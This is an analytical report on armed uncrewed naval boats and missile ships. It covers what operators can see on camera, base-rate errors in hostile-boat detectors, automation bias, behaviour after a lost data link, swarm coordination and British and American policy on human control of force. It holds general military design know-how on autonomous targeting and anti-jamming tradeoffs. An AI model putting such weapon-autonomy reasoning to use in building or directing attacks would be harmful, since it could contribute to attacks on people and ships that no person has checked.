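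Ukraine has used such weapons in combat. TechRadar reports that Ukraine's Magura boats have shot down Russian helicopters with adapted R-73 air-to-air missiles. The allied firings in the table all took place in tests or exercises, where organisers can clear the area beforehand. For ULAQ's firing, Turkish ships and aircraft kept merchant vessels away, so the target was known in advance and the operator did not have to tell an attacker from a fishing boat.

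### What the operator can see

A camera may show a boat clearly without showing what the people aboard are doing. For example, a weapon station might have a daylight camera 1,920 pixels wide and a thermal camera 640 pixels wide, both zoomed in to a 2° field of view. At 4 km, each picture would cover a width of about 140 metres of sea.

| Distance | 7-metre boat seen from the side | Person half a metre wide |
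|---|---|---|
| 4 km, daylight camera | 96 pixels | 7 pixels |
| 4 km, thermal camera | 32 pixels | 2 pixels |
| 1 km, daylight camera | 385 pixels | 28 pixels |
| 1 km, thermal camera | 128 pixels | 9 pixels |

A long-used rule of thumb for military cameras is that an observer needs about 2 pixels across an object to notice it, 8 to tell its general type, and 13 to identify it more exactly. So at 4 km the operator can probably recognise a small open boat, but cannot tell whether someone aboard is holding a rifle or a fishing rod. Haze, spray and video compression reduce the detail further.

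As the craft approaches, the operator can see it more clearly but has less time to act. At 40 knots, a craft 4 km away arrives in a little over three minutes. From 1 km it takes 49 seconds, and in that time the operator may have to issue a warning, wait for a reply, get permission and fire. If four craft approach together, the operator has about 12 seconds for each. Automatic detection and ranking would help most in this situation, but the operator would also have the least time to check the software's work.

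A second camera angle from a drone or another boat would help, as would a longer zoom and detecting suspicious craft further out. The navy could also place the armed boat well ahead of whatever it is protecting, so that the operator can wait for a better picture without putting a crewed ship at risk. Because the operator of an uncrewed boat is in no personal danger, they can hold fire for longer than a frightened gunner on deck.

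### Relying on the software's label

Software that scores well in tests can still be wrong most of the times it labels a boat "hostile" if few boats in the area are hostile. Suppose a program correctly flags 95% of hostile boats and wrongly flags 5% of innocent ones. If one in every 1,000 boats near a busy harbour is hostile, the program will flag 95 hostile boats and 4,995 innocent ones out of every 100,000, so fewer than 2% of its alerts will be correct. In a closed war zone where half the boats are hostile, 95% of its alerts would be correct.

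The program may also do worse at sea than in tests. Dahlgren's engineers trained their later image detector, built for army vehicles, on public image collections and pictures they gathered themselves. The US Department of Defense lists differences between training data and real missions as a cause of inappropriate behaviour. For example, a detector trained mostly on images of American pleasure boats might mislabel a wooden fishing boat in the Gulf.

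An operator should catch these errors, but experiments suggest that people often do not. Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh (1993) asked volunteers to fly a simple simulator while automation monitored the engine gauges and occasionally missed a fault (*Performance Consequences of Automation-Induced "Complacency"*). Volunteers whose automation had constant reliability noticed 33% of the faults it missed, compared with 82% for those whose automation varied in reliability. When monitoring the gauges was their only task, volunteers noticed nearly all the failures.

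An operator running several boats is more like the busy volunteers than like those who had one task. This is a good reason to keep driving and weapons as separate jobs, as ULAQ and Rattler do. The result also suggests that operators may be less attentive when software is right for months than when it regularly makes mistakes. Navies could insert false labels during training to keep operators used to finding them.

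Horowitz and Kahn (2024), in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, studied a task closer to targeting. They asked 9,000 adults in nine countries to identify aircraft as friendly or hostile, with advice from a human analyst or an AI system. People with the least experience of AI were slightly inclined to distrust it. Those with a little more knowledge tended to rely on it too much, and this tendency levelled off among those who knew most. The participants were members of the public, and nobody's life depended on their answers, so the results cannot be used to estimate an error rate for trained naval gunners. They suggest that a short introduction to the software might make operators more trusting without making them better at spotting its mistakes.

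Keeping software out of identification would not remove the danger, because people can misread accurate data under stress. In July 1988 the crew of the American cruiser USS Vincennes shot down an Iranian airliner, killing all 290 people aboard. The ship's combat system had correctly recorded the aircraft climbing, but members of the crew, under stress, reported that it was descending towards them. A better design would let the software and the operator check each other, for instance by having the operator describe the contact before seeing the software's label. This takes a few extra seconds, which an operator can spare on harbour patrol but is much less likely to have during a missile attack.

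### Britain's Type 91

The Type 91, Britain's planned missile ship, would separate the person who decides to fire from the target much more completely than a gunboat does. It would carry air-defence and strike missiles. The UK Ministry of Defence's *Defence Investment Plan* (2026) groups it with the Type 94, an uncrewed radar ship, and the Common Combat Vessel, a crewed warship described as the "central brain" that connects and controls the others. The ministry wants a prototype missile ship by 2030 and the whole air-defence system from the early 2030s. The system would eventually replace the Type 45 destroyers.

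A Type 94 or the crewed ship would detect an incoming aircraft or missile by radar. Computers on the crewed ship would combine the radar tracks and help identify the object. Someone aboard would presumably authorise the launch, and the Type 91 would receive a command to fire, along with the target's position and course. In GB News' *Robot warships armed with 128 missiles to boost Royal Navy firepower*, a BAE engineer describes a similar arrangement in which the command ship carries the main radar and identifies targets, while the other ship adds missiles.

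On a gunboat, the camera beside the gun shows the operator the target, and if the picture is bad, the operator knows to hold fire. The Type 91 may have no view of its target. The person on the crewed ship would see the target as a symbol on a display and judge it by its speed, height, course and radio signals. A mistake in combining the tracks could send a missile at the wrong object, and equipment on the launching ship might not reveal the mistake.

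The crew may also have less time to approve a launch. By the radio line-of-sight formula, a radar 30 metres above the sea can first detect a missile flying at 5 metres from about 32 km away. A missile travelling at 300 metres per second covers that distance in about 105 seconds. An uncrewed radar ship 30 km closer to the threat could add up to 100 seconds, which is one of the best arguments for spreading the fleet out. Even so, a crew facing ten missiles at once might have to approve a general response instead of each launch. Many crewed warships already have automatic modes for such attacks, and British policy on human involvement would have to cover using these modes to fire from an uncrewed ship.

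The US Navy has shown that parts of the idea work. In September 2021 its uncrewed ship Ranger fired an SM-6, a large air-defence missile, from a container launcher, according to TechRadar. The Saildrone also acted on target data passed to it at the RIMPAC exercise. But launching one or two missiles in an exercise is much easier than coordinating several ships against a mass attack while an enemy jams their links.

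Britain may not yet have a missile launcher suited to uncrewed boats. In June 2026 the ministry asked companies for missile silos that need little maintenance or contact with operators, and acknowledged that current and planned silos need a lot of both. Naval Technology reports that the American Mk 41 launcher is thought to need about half an hour of maintenance a day, and that saltwater has caused a growing number of hatch failures. The new silos would have to stay ready to fire for 30 days without human interaction, according to UK Defence Journal's *Britain's new drone command warship hull design to be chosen*. A launcher with the Mk 41's needs would miss about 15 hours of maintenance in that time.

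The American guide recommends the usual safeguard of loading weapons as late as possible, but the Type 91 would have to sail with its missiles already loaded to stay ready for thirty days. Its designers could still leave the launch circuits unpowered until the crewed ship armed them. They would also need a way to deal with a missile that ignites but doesn't leave its silo, or one that fails to ignite on command, with no engineer aboard to inspect it.

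The Type 91's design is still at an early stage. It began as extra missile capacity for a planned destroyer, the Type 83 (UK Defence Journal, *Britain wants a missile carrying drone warship*). Britain has since replaced the Type 83 with the Common Combat Vessel, a crewed ship with a larger role in controlling the others (UK government, *At least six new air defence warships to defend UK waters*). A minister has said construction schedules will depend on the concept and assessment phases (UK Defence Journal, *Uncrewed missile ship prototype to join British fleet by 2030*).

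In the Lowy Institute's *Uncrewed and untested*, Parker objects that Britain is planning its future fleet around large uncrewed ships before experiments have resolved the difficulties. The objection is strong because the Type 45s begin to retire in 2035 and the ministry has cancelled the conventional alternative. A prototype in 2030 would leave about five years to find out whether a crew can identify targets, approve launches and keep control of several missile ships at once.

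## Attack boats, loitering munitions and swarms

The operator of a machine gun decides to fire a second or two before the bullets arrive. With a one-way attack boat, or a loitering munition (a small armed aircraft that can search or wait before it dives on a target), the decision may come minutes before impact. During that time the weapon has to keep track of its target or find it again, while the target moves and other vessels come and go. The operator can watch the approach and call off the attack as long as the data link works. If it fails, what happens next depends on choices engineers and commanders made before the boat sailed.

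### A link that fails 3 miles from the target

Suppose an operator approves an attack on a merchant ship carrying enemy weapons. The attack boat is travelling at 40 knots and loses its link to the operator 3 nautical miles from the target. It takes another 4.5 minutes to arrive. At 15 knots, the merchant ship moves 1.1 nautical miles in that time, about ten times the length of a 200-metre freighter.

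If the boat heads for the ship's last reported position, it will reach empty water or the wrong vessel. It could aim ahead of the ship, but that works only if the ship holds its course. A ship that turns 30° just as the link fails ends up about 0.6 miles from the predicted spot. If the ship might have turned in any direction, it could be anywhere in a circle of about 4 square miles. In a shipping lane with one vessel for every 2 square miles, that circle would also contain two other vessels on average.

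Designers can deal with this in three ways.

| Design | What the operator approves | What the software decides after the link fails | What can go wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Abort without contact | This ship, for as long as the link works | Nothing about the target | An enemy can stop the attack by jamming |
| Continue to the approved target | This ship | Whether the vessel ahead is still the same ship | Nobody can call off a mistaken or outdated attack |
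| Search for a target | A type of ship in a certain area | Which vessel to attack | The boat may hit a ship that no person has looked at |

A boat designed to abort its attack when it loses its control link gives people the most control, but it is also the easiest to defeat. A jammer aboard the target works best at close range, where the boat has to finish its attack. After it turns away, the boat still carries its explosive charge. Unless it can disarm itself and wait somewhere safe, it becomes a hazard much like a drifting mine.

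A boat that continues to a bridge or pier needs only coordinates, because the target does not move. To hit a ship, the software must keep a camera or radar track on the vessel the operator approved, and smoke, spray or a crossing ferry can break that track. By the usual definition, this boat has a human in the loop because a person approved that particular attack. But nobody can stop it for 4.5 minutes, even if the ship's crew surrenders and the law requires the attacker to call off the attack.

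A boat that searches for targets also selects them, which a human operator would otherwise do. Its software has the same problem as a detector that labels boats "hostile" near a busy harbour, where most alerts are false.

Engineers can also limit when a boat may continue its attack after losing its link. If it may continue only when the link fails within the last mile, it is out of human control for at most 90 seconds, and the target ship moves less than 0.4 miles in that time. This makes jamming less useful to the enemy without letting the boat act for long on an old approval.

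Outsiders usually cannot tell whether a maker has designed its boat to follow one approved ship or to look for a ship by itself. Aselsan claims that the Albatros-S can continue its task without communications, which would be true of either design.

### Loitering munitions launched from boats

The operator of a loitering munition can decide whether to attack twice, once before launch and again before the dive. In between, the munition's camera sends back a picture that improves as the munition gets closer. The boat stays at a distance and serves only as the launcher.

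According to Hill, in *Exercise Digital Talon Advances Unmanned Lethality at Sea*, the Switchblade 300, a small American munition, has a range of up to 20 km and a sprint speed of 100 mph, and an operator can abort its attack. At that speed it takes about 45 seconds to fly 2 km, and seven and a half minutes to fly 20 km. The operator can use this time to notice a mistake, as long as the video arrives. To handle a loss of video, the munition needs one of the same three designs as an attack boat. Aborting is easier for a munition, however, because it can ditch in the sea and its warhead weighs a few kilograms at most.

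In an early test of the idea in 2021, the American and British navies fired a Switchblade 300 from MADFOX, an experimental British USV, during a NATO exercise off Portugal, according to Scott, in *Switchblade 300 fired from USV as part of US/UK sensor-to-shooter demo*. A Puma, a small reconnaissance drone, supplied targeting information and relayed communications. The navies wanted to show that they could pass control of each other's craft between four control systems, two from US Navy research centres, one from the British defence ministry and one from the munition's maker.

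That flexibility is useful if one station loses contact, but it complicates the human decision. One person might watch the drone's pictures, another approve the attack and a third control the munition, possibly in different navies. Handing over control in flight would also require passing on the earlier approval or cancelling it.

The American firings from the Devil Ray, a fast USV made by Martac, are more clearly documented. On 23 October 2023 the US Fifth Fleet's Task Force 59, which tests uncrewed systems in the Middle East, fired several munitions from the boat in the Gulf. Binnie reports in *US 5th Fleet arms USV with loitering munitions* that a human operator ashore made the engagement decisions and that every munition hit. The navy called the weapon the Lethal Miniature Aerial Missile System, and Hill believes it was the Switchblade 300.

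According to the navy's news release, which Hill reprints, crewed ships and uncrewed craft worked together to identify a boat playing the enemy before the Devil Ray fired. Binnie describes a video in which the munition's camera feed guides it to a stationary floating target.

This is good evidence that a person decided on each engagement, but it is less clear whether "engagement decisions" means approving the launch, the dive or both. The test was also fairly easy because the target was stationary and the link worked, and it did not show what the munition does if the picture freezes halfway.

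One boat can carry many such weapons. The US Marine Corps has tried a 40-foot USV with an eight-cell launcher for the Hero-120, which can stay in the air for about an hour. If all eight were in flight, an operator could not properly study every video feed at once, so software would have to monitor most of them and alert the operator when it found something. The operator could still approve attacks one at a time, as long as no munition ran short of battery power while waiting.

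### The Albatros-S test of October 2023

Turkey's best-known test of an attack boat took place off Mersin on 8 October 2023. According to Naval News' *SINKEX*, a remotely piloted Bayraktar TB2 aircraft detected a 22-metre target ship, and the control station then directed eight Albatros-S boats towards it. One boat, which Aselsan had specially fitted with a warhead, hit the ship, which sank within minutes. The defence ministry, quoted by Overt Defense, also said the boats were "directed to a target" that the aircraft had found.

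Someone at the control station, or someone giving that station its orders, therefore chose the ship before the attack began, rather than the boats choosing it themselves. The accounts don't establish whether an operator steered the last stretch using the boat's camera or the software followed the ship by itself.

The ministry called the trial the world's first swarm attack to combine uncrewed boats with an uncrewed aircraft, according to Daily Sabah's *In global 1st, Turkish naval drones sink ship in UAV-backed trial* (2023). Eight boats approached together, but only one attacked. There was one target and one warhead, so the boats did not have to divide targets among themselves. The organisers had also cleaned the fuel and oil out of the target ship beforehand. Neither Daily Sabah nor Naval News gives the target ship's speed or mentions any other vessel that the boats had to tell apart from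 it.

In another test, in December 2025, an Albatros-S hit a target at sea while receiving command data through a Bayraktar TB3, an uncrewed aircraft that had taken off from the warship TCG Anadolu. Daily Sabah's *Turkish drone teams with kamikaze naval vessel in landmark joint operation* (2025) reports that the aircraft "commanded" the boat. Aselsan itself says the aircraft "enabled the long-range command and control" of the boat, which sounds more like a relay between the boat and its human operators.

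If it was a relay, the test showed a way to keep a person in contact with an attack boat far beyond the horizon. Such contact reduces the need for the boat to finish an attack on its own.

### Other Turkish attack boats

Turkish companies make stronger claims about target-finding software on other attack boats. The Çaka, which can also travel just below the surface, uses a library of images to identify its target, according to *IDEF 2023* (Karle, 2023). Four companies unveiled a model of it in July 2023. Its charge explodes when the boat hits the target or when the operator sets it off.

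Those two triggers give the operator different amounts of control. If only the operator could detonate the charge, a person would make the final decision at the moment of impact. A contact trigger detonates the charge when the boat hits anything, so the operator can set it off earlier but may be unable to prevent the explosion. A separate arming command, sent late in the approach, would restore some of that control, but only while the link works.

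Aselsan's TUFAN has the boldest description. Unmanned Systems Technology's product listing, *TUFAN*, describes it as having "AI and image-based target detection and engagement" for autonomous attacks. Detection could mean only that the software marks a ship on a screen. Engagement could mean that the software steers the boat into a ship the operator has chosen, or that it also chooses the ship.

Ozberk is more careful, attributing to Aselsan the claim that vision-based systems support navigation, obstacle avoidance and target detection, and adding that the boat's degree of autonomy and control arrangements are not public. Ares Shipyard has announced that TUFAN completed sea trials but has not said which systems the trials tested. Neither company has announced an order. The product listing is therefore best read as showing what Aselsan wants to sell, and is weak evidence of what the boat does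 today.

Another company, STM, unveiled its YAKTU attack boat on 6 May 2026 (STM, 2026). The boat can exceed 50 knots, and STM says several can carry out coordinated missions with the help of AI. At 50 knots, the boat in the worked example would arrive in 3.6 minutes. This would shorten the time it runs without control, but would also give an operator less time to reconsider.

### What Ukraine says about Sea Baby

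Ukraine has used attack boats in combat far more than any navy covered here, so its statements are a useful comparison. Its security service, the SBU, builds and operates the Sea Baby. Blackburn (2025) reports in *Ukraine unveils upgraded 'Sea Baby' drone it says can strike anywhere* that crews steer the boats from a van full of screens. Livingstone (2026) also reports in *Ukraine is launching strike-drones from everything* that people mainly pilot the boats remotely, but adds that AI-assisted targeting and navigation let the boats operate autonomously when the enemy jams their communications.

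The Security Service of Ukraine's *SSU demonstrates new generation of legendary Sea Baby maritime drones* (2025) describes two boats, one with a machine gun and one with a ten-round rocket launcher. It mentions an "auto-capture and target recognition system" only for the machine-gun mount. That system helps to aim a gun, and is little evidence of whether an explosive boat can choose a ship and finish an attack by itself.

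The SBU said in December 2024 that Sea Babies with automatic aiming and target acquisition had fought Russian helicopters and aircraft in Kerch Bay, according to Ukrainska Pravda's *Ukraine's Security Service unveils upgraded Sea Baby maritime drones with 1,500km range* (2025). Automation is easier to justify in such a fight than in a shipping lane, because a helicopter attacking a small boat leaves little time to aim and civilian aircraft are unlikely to be flying low over a battle.

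Blackburn reports that SBU Brigadier General Ivan Lukashevych also spoke of AI-assisted friend-or-foe targeting at the October 2025 unveiling. Those two categories are not enough on the Black Sea, because neutral grain ships also sail there. A program that treated every vessel outside its list of friends as an enemy would attack them. The SBU's system may well have a separate category for neutral ships, but the SBU has not published how it works.

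Ukraine has also protected part of the data link. According to Livingstone, Sea Babies can now launch six to eight small attack drones, some of which trail a fibre-optic cable that radio jamming cannot affect. The boat therefore receives the picture from these drones until impact. But the picture still travels from the boat to the operator by radio or satellite, so jamming that link would stop the operator from seeing it.

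### What a swarm shares

A swarm is a group of uncrewed craft that exchange data and adjust to one another, so one order can move them all. They can share three kinds of information, and each successive kind involves the software in a later step of the firing sequence.

In the simplest form of coordination, each boat broadcasts its location, course and speed, and the others use this to keep formation and avoid collisions. In a more advanced form, the boats also divide up tasks. On a harbour patrol, one boat might approach a suspicious craft while two others block its way out, and another boat could take over if one broke down.

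When the boats share targets, they pool their tracks of other vessels, so a boat with a poor view can head for a ship that only its neighbour's radar has detected. But if one boat wrongly labels a fishing vessel hostile and shares that label, all eight may carry it, and an operator could easily mistake the eight matching labels for eight separate confirmations.

The messages often travel over a mesh network, in which every boat relays data for the others, so an operator who can reach only the nearest boat can still send orders to the rest. Aselsan developed such a network for the Albatros-S, according to Daily Sabah's *Türkiye touts herd feature of its unmanned maritime vessels* (2022).

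Naval News says the Albatros-S can perform tasks in formation "independent of central control". In swarm engineering, this usually means that no single boat or station has to direct every movement. A person may still have chosen the target.

### One approval for several boats

Approving each boat's attack separately gives an operator the most control, but it takes time. An operator who spends 10 seconds on each of eight boats finishes after 80 seconds, and a boat at 40 knots travels 0.9 nautical miles in that time. Navies that buy swarms will want one approval to cover several boats.

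An operator might approve one ship as a target and let several boats attack it, with the software deciding only the order and direction of the attacks. The software would also need a rule for the remaining boats after the first hit, which may sink the ship or make its crew surrender. The safest rule is for them to wait until the operator has checked the damage, but a navy may want all the boats to strike together so that the ship's guns cannot stop them one by one.

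If the operator approves a list of ships, the software could decide which boat attacks which ship. A person would still have chosen every target, and it matters fairly little which boat attacks it, unless reassigning a boat sends it past a passenger ferry. But if the operator approves "warships in this area", the software has to decide which vessels count as warships. One approval would cover attacks on ships that the operator may never have seen.

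Calling off a swarm is harder than calling off one boat. Suppose each boat in a swarm of eight has a 95% chance of receiving the order to stop, independently of the others. The chance that all eight receive it is 0.95⁸, or about 66%, so at least one boat would carry on in about a third of cases. A mesh network improves these odds by passing the order between boats, but jamming may cut off the whole group at once. Requiring each boat to abort when it stops receiving permission avoids this problem but makes the swarm easier to defeat by jamming.

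### Evidence of swarms choosing targets

Turkey has shown that its boats can move together. Daily Sabah describes how it tested the Albatros-S in stages in 2022. A small group first avoided obstacles and approached a target. A group led by a different boat, the Mir, then intercepted a craft acting as a foreign vessel. In December, eight boats drove off a "suspicious" boat, and the official video showed automatic target detection and a joint approach.

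İsmail Demir, then Turkey's procurement chief, said the eight boats could perform different tasks, share sub-tasks and split into smaller groups. Defence Turkey's *ASELSAN Demonstrates Swarm Capability with 8 ALBATROS-S USVs* (2023) translates part of this as "share orders", which makes the boats sound more independent than the Turkish wording in CNN Türk's *8'li İDA sürüsü göreve hazır* does. In the same statement, Demir listed "engagement" of suspicious craft among the swarm's basic abilities, but the word may mean interception rather than the use of weapons, since the boats in the video drove the other craft away.

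Detecting a boat automatically is also different from choosing to attack it. In the December demonstration the swarm faced one obvious boat, and in the 2023 test the control station supplied the target. Neither event required the uncrewed boats to pick between several ships or leave a neutral one alone.

A general in Ukraine's SBU said its control system can coordinate dozens of drones at once in a single network, according to RBC-Ukraine's *Drone that changed naval warfare* (2025). People at mobile command posts could still be choosing every target in such a network. The newsletter article *Ukraine Develops Aquatic Drones* says three to five Maguras, the attack boats of Ukraine's military intelligence, can surround a ship autonomously, but human operators detonate them.

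| Boats | Evidence of coordinated movement | Evidence of coordinated target choice |
|---|---|---|
| Albatros-S, 2022 | Joint interception by up to eight boats | Automatic detection of a boat, with no choice between targets described |
| Albatros-S, October 2023 | Eight boats approached one ship | None, since the control station directed them to it |
| TUFAN and YAKTU | Makers' claims | Makers' claims of AI-based engagement (TUFAN) or coordination (YAKTU) |
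| Sea Baby | An SBU general's claim of networked control | None in the SBU's public statements |
| Magura | A newsletter's report that groups surround a ship | None, since operators detonate the boats |

A convincing test would include several possible targets, some neutral vessels and at least two armed boats. The organisers would have to publish what the operators approved, which ships the software chose and how often it was wrong. No public test of these boats appears to have met those conditions.

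An ordinary computer can easily match eight boats to eight approved ships. Telling an enemy ship from a neutral one in haze, at night or among decoys is much harder, and a swarm that cannot do it reliably would only spread one boat's mistake across several targets.

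## What national policies require of the person who uses force

Software could already fire a boat's gun, so national policy is the main reason a person still does. British and American policies call for human "involvement" or "judgment" suited to the situation, but neither requires a person to approve every attack. Both leave officials and commanders to decide how much involvement or judgment is enough.

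### A ten-minute approval for a marked zone

Such wording would allow the following use of an armed patrol boat guarding an anchorage. An officer marks a circle on the chart with a radius of 1 nautical mile, checks the radar and camera pictures, and then approves fire for ten minutes on any craft that enters the circle at more than 25 knots. Within those limits, the boat's software may fire without further approval.

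Nobody approves individual attacks, so the operator is at best on the loop. If the link fails and the software keeps its permission to fire, nobody can stop the gun until the ten minutes are up.

The officer's approval can apply to craft that are well outside the circle when it is given. A craft at 30 knots travels 5 nautical miles in ten minutes, so any craft that fast within 6 nautical miles of the centre could enter before the approval ends. That area is about 113 square nautical miles, and an officer who checked only the circle would have looked at less than 3% of it.

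Speed is also a crude sign of hostility, because pilot boats, police launches and private speedboats travel fast too. Suppose one innocent craft crosses the circle at that speed every two hours on average, at random times. The chance of at least one arriving in ten minutes is

1 − e^(−10/120) ≈ 8%

If the officer keeps renewing the approval for six hours, the chance rises to about 95%. A time limit therefore protects people only if someone looks again before each renewal.

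Supervision helps if the software gives the operator time to act. A craft at 30 knots takes two minutes to get from the edge of the circle to the centre. The operator could use most of that time to look at the craft and warn it, but has little chance to intervene if the software fires the gun as soon as the craft crosses the edge.

### Britain's 2022 standard

The UK Ministry of Defence set out British policy in *Ambitious, Safe and Responsible* (June 2022). The ministry accepts AI in weapons but says it is "not acceptable" for a weapon to identify, select and attack targets without "context-appropriate human involvement". It also says that Britain has no "fully autonomous" weapons and does not intend to develop them.

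A gunboat easily meets this standard if its operator chooses the target and presses the trigger. The standard matters more for a boat whose software could choose targets, such as an attack boat that searches for a type of ship, or the patrol boat in the marked-zone example.

The ministry wants people involved throughout a weapon's life, from design to use. This presumably includes the work of engineers, testers and the officer who sets the limits. The ministry says human control will vary with the context and the system, but people must be able to exercise judgement over the outcome. The official responsible for a system should not accept it unless they can control it in proportion to the risks. These requirements do not include a person acting at the moment of attack.

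When the former cabinet minister Theresa Villiers asked in the House of Commons whether weapons should always be under direct human control, the defence procurement minister, James Cartlidge, repeated the less strict 2022 standard instead of agreeing, according to Forces News' *UK has no intention of developing fully autonomous weapon systems*.

The scope of the promise not to develop "fully autonomous" weapons depends on how the term is defined, and the definition has changed. Watts's *Written Evidence (AIW0014)*, submitted to a parliamentary committee, cites a withdrawn British doctrine that reserved the term for machines able to understand higher-level intent. A gun that fires at anything faster than 25 knots would not have counted as fully autonomous under that doctrine because it lacks this ability.

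The Financial Times' *UK military looks at allowing lethal strikes without human approval* quotes a 2024 submission to the UN in which the British government defined such weapons as ones that operate without context-appropriate human involvement, or outside human responsibility and accountability. This definition is better in one way, because it can cover a very simple machine. But it makes the promise circular, because Britain is promising not to build weapons that lack whatever human involvement it considers appropriate.

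Watts also defines an autonomous weapon more broadly, as one that selects targets and applies force "without immediate human control or intervention". The patrol boat with a ten-minute approval fits that definition. Britain could therefore operate an autonomous weapon in the usual sense and still say, accurately by its own definition, that it has no fully autonomous weapons.

### The 2024 directive, JSP 936

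The 2022 policy left open how officers would know what was acceptable, and a member of the House of Lords asked the ministry about this in September 2022. The defence minister replied that officials were still exploring how to deliver the policy and would explain the concept further (Goldie, 2022, *Autonomous Weapons*). She added that legal reviews of new weapons feed into the instructions for using them.

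In November 2024, the UK Ministry of Defence issued more detailed rules in JSP 936, *Dependable Artificial Intelligence (AI) in Defence*, a directive for everyone in the ministry who develops or uses AI. It bases the ministry's policy on "meaningful human control", exercised through context-appropriate human involvement. Many campaigners for a treaty on autonomous weapons use the same phrase.

The directive has no list of permitted or forbidden systems. The ministry argues that compliance depends on how a system does something, not on what it does. It accepts that some ideas might be impossible to carry out responsibly, but thinks it much more likely that a team could make a given idea acceptable by changing the weapon or the larger system around it.

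Engineers taking this approach to the patrol boat would probably ask what would make the ten-minute approval safe enough. They might shrink the circle, send up a drone for a second view, or make the software announce each target and wait 20 seconds before firing. They could also make the approval lapse whenever the link fails. Each change would give the operator more control, and together they would make the boat much safer. But the engineers would rarely conclude that they should not build the weapon.

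The ministry describes the directive as in many ways an "aiming point", because many of the supporting tools were still in development. A team that cannot yet meet a requirement should understand the risk and plan how to comply, so a project could apparently continue while it still fell short. The ministry also undertook to review the directive at least every two years, with the first review due by November 2026.

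### Al Carns and the human "out of the loop"

In May 2026, Al Carns, then Britain's armed forces minister, told the Financial Times that a human must always be in the loop, but that Britain also needs "the ability to take the human out of the loop when required". He argued that Britain's adversaries would not care about keeping a human in the loop. He also said that some British missiles can already fly forward, identify targets and strike them.

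Carns said his views were consistent with government policy and that Britain would keep to its rules. His views might meet the 2022 standard if he meant that an officer would set a zone, a time limit and a type of target beforehand, because a human would still be involved, though no longer in the loop. The newspaper also reports that some officials want human involvement to be optional, which would clearly break that standard.

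Jessica Dorsey, an international lawyer at Utrecht University, told the newspaper that no British commitment explicitly bans removing humans from targeting decisions. She warned that removing them could put heavy pressure on the law governing responsibility, foreseeability and the protection of civilians.

On an armed boat, "when required" most likely refers to jamming or to an attack too fast for people to handle. These call for different rules because the operator may still have a working link during a missile attack and be able to stop the gun, while nobody can stop it under jamming. A policy that allowed an exception for fast attacks would not automatically justify one for jamming.

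Semafor's *Militaries mull the use of AI in war* (2026) reports that other NATO countries are debating whether to relax their limits, and that AI-guided drones in Ukraine are increasingly able to choose their own targets.

A government could also go beyond exceptions and make automated targeting the normal arrangement, with people intervening only occasionally. How much control people would lose depends on which steps "targeting" covers. Software could find ships, combine radar tracks and suggest a weapon by default while people kept control of the decision to fire. If "targeting" includes authorising an attack, the attack would go ahead unless an operator stopped it, even if the operator was busy or had lost the link.

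This distinction will matter in the Digital Targeting Web, which Britain is building at a planned cost of £1.8 billion over four years. The UK Ministry of Defence says the network will connect "sensors, deciders, and effectors" so that British forces can strike faster. *The UK's Digital Targeting Web*, published by the British defence think tank RUSI, includes maritime forces among those the network has to connect. A USV in the network could be the sensor that finds a target or the "effector" that attacks it. The "decider" could be a person in a headquarters who has never seen the boat's camera picture, so it is important to record who approved what.

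### A disputed line in the Defence Investment Plan

*The UK’s Drones Won’t Always Ask Permission to Fire* (2026), a post on the aviation blog MiGFlug, claims that Britain has already accepted, in its June 2026 Defence Investment Plan, that some weapons will make targeting decisions without a human authorising each strike. The post does not quote the passage or give a page number.

The plan's passages on autonomy, AI, targeting, maritime forces, land forces, aircraft and weapons contain no such statement. The UK Government's *UK drone transformation to strengthen Armed Forces*, the press release that announced the spending on drones, does not contain one either. It lists armed autonomous drones and uncrewed missile ships but does not say who would approve their attacks. The blog's claim may rest on reading "autonomous" as "fires by itself". The claim is not good evidence of British policy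 because no quotation supports it.

In a passage about armed boats, the plan says the UK Ministry of Defence is spending £120 million this financial year to support a multinational mission in the Strait of Hormuz, including on fast autonomous boats to "sense, track, identify, and defeat potential threats". These tasks range from detection to the use of force, and the ministry does not say which of them a person performs. The right amount of human involvement could be high there because the strait is one of the world's busiest tanker routes.

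The ministry promises new policy frameworks on dependable AI and its responsible use, which could settle the matter, but different ministers will have to approve them. Drone Wars UK's *UK Military Drone and AI Programmes* (2026) notes that since the start of the summer Andy Burnham has replaced Keir Starmer as prime minister and Wes Streeting has become the year's third defence secretary. In February the government also began a review of how it regulates uncrewed and autonomous systems in defence.

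### The American directive

US Department of Defense Directive 3000.09, reissued on 25 January 2023, requires designers to let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", as The Cove, the Australian Army's professional journal, explains. Breaking Defense (2024) points out that American policy has never required a human in the loop, though many people take the phrase to mean that. The Patriot and Aegis air-defence systems have long had fully automatic modes for attacks that are too fast or too large for people to handle.

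The directive classifies weapons by who selects the target. A semi-autonomous weapon engages only targets that an operator has selected. An autonomous weapon can select and engage targets by itself once someone has activated it. Senior officials must normally approve an autonomous weapon before development and again before use. The US Navy's armed 40-foot boat of 2019 would be semi-autonomous, because its operator chose the targets. The patrol boat with a ten-minute approval would be autonomous.

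The 2023 version exempts some supervised weapons from the senior review, including those that defend deployed uncrewed vessels against "materiel" (equipment) targets. A gun that shoots down a drone diving at the boat fits this description well. A speedboat is also equipment but usually has people aboard, so it is much less clear whether the exemption would cover the patrol boat. The wording also refers to defending the uncrewed vessel itself, whereas the patrol boat is guarding an anchorage.

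Other parts of the directive are more specific than anything in the British standard. A weapon must complete its attacks within the time and area its commander intended. If it can't, it must stop or ask the operator for further input. The patrol boat would therefore have to stop firing after ten minutes and hold fire outside the circle. But the directive does not limit how long a period or how large an area the commander may set.

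Under the original version, issued in 2012, a semi-autonomous weapon on an uncrewed platform that lost contact with its operator also could not choose targets that an operator had not already selected. An attack boat that lost contact could therefore continue towards a ship its operator had approved, but could not search for another.

Some American officers want a stricter rule. DiNapoli (2026), in *The End of the Loop*, argues that the department should adopt meaningful human control. "Control" is arguably more demanding than "judgment", because an officer can exercise judgment before the boat sails, while control suggests being able to affect what it does afterwards.

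### Israel and Turkey

Israel and Turkey build many of the best-known armed boats, and both have been reluctant to accept new international rules. In November 2023 they abstained when a UN General Assembly committee voted on the assembly's first resolution on autonomous weapons. Britain and the United States were among the 164 states in favour. Abstaining was a sign of considerable caution, because the resolution mainly asked the UN secretary-general to collect states' views and write a report.

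In earlier UN talks, Israeli delegates argued that people exercise judgment throughout a weapon's development, testing and approval, as well as in the decision to use it. Their position resembles the British idea of human involvement throughout a weapon's life. The Israeli position would allow software on a Protector to choose a target within limits that people had set and tested beforehand.

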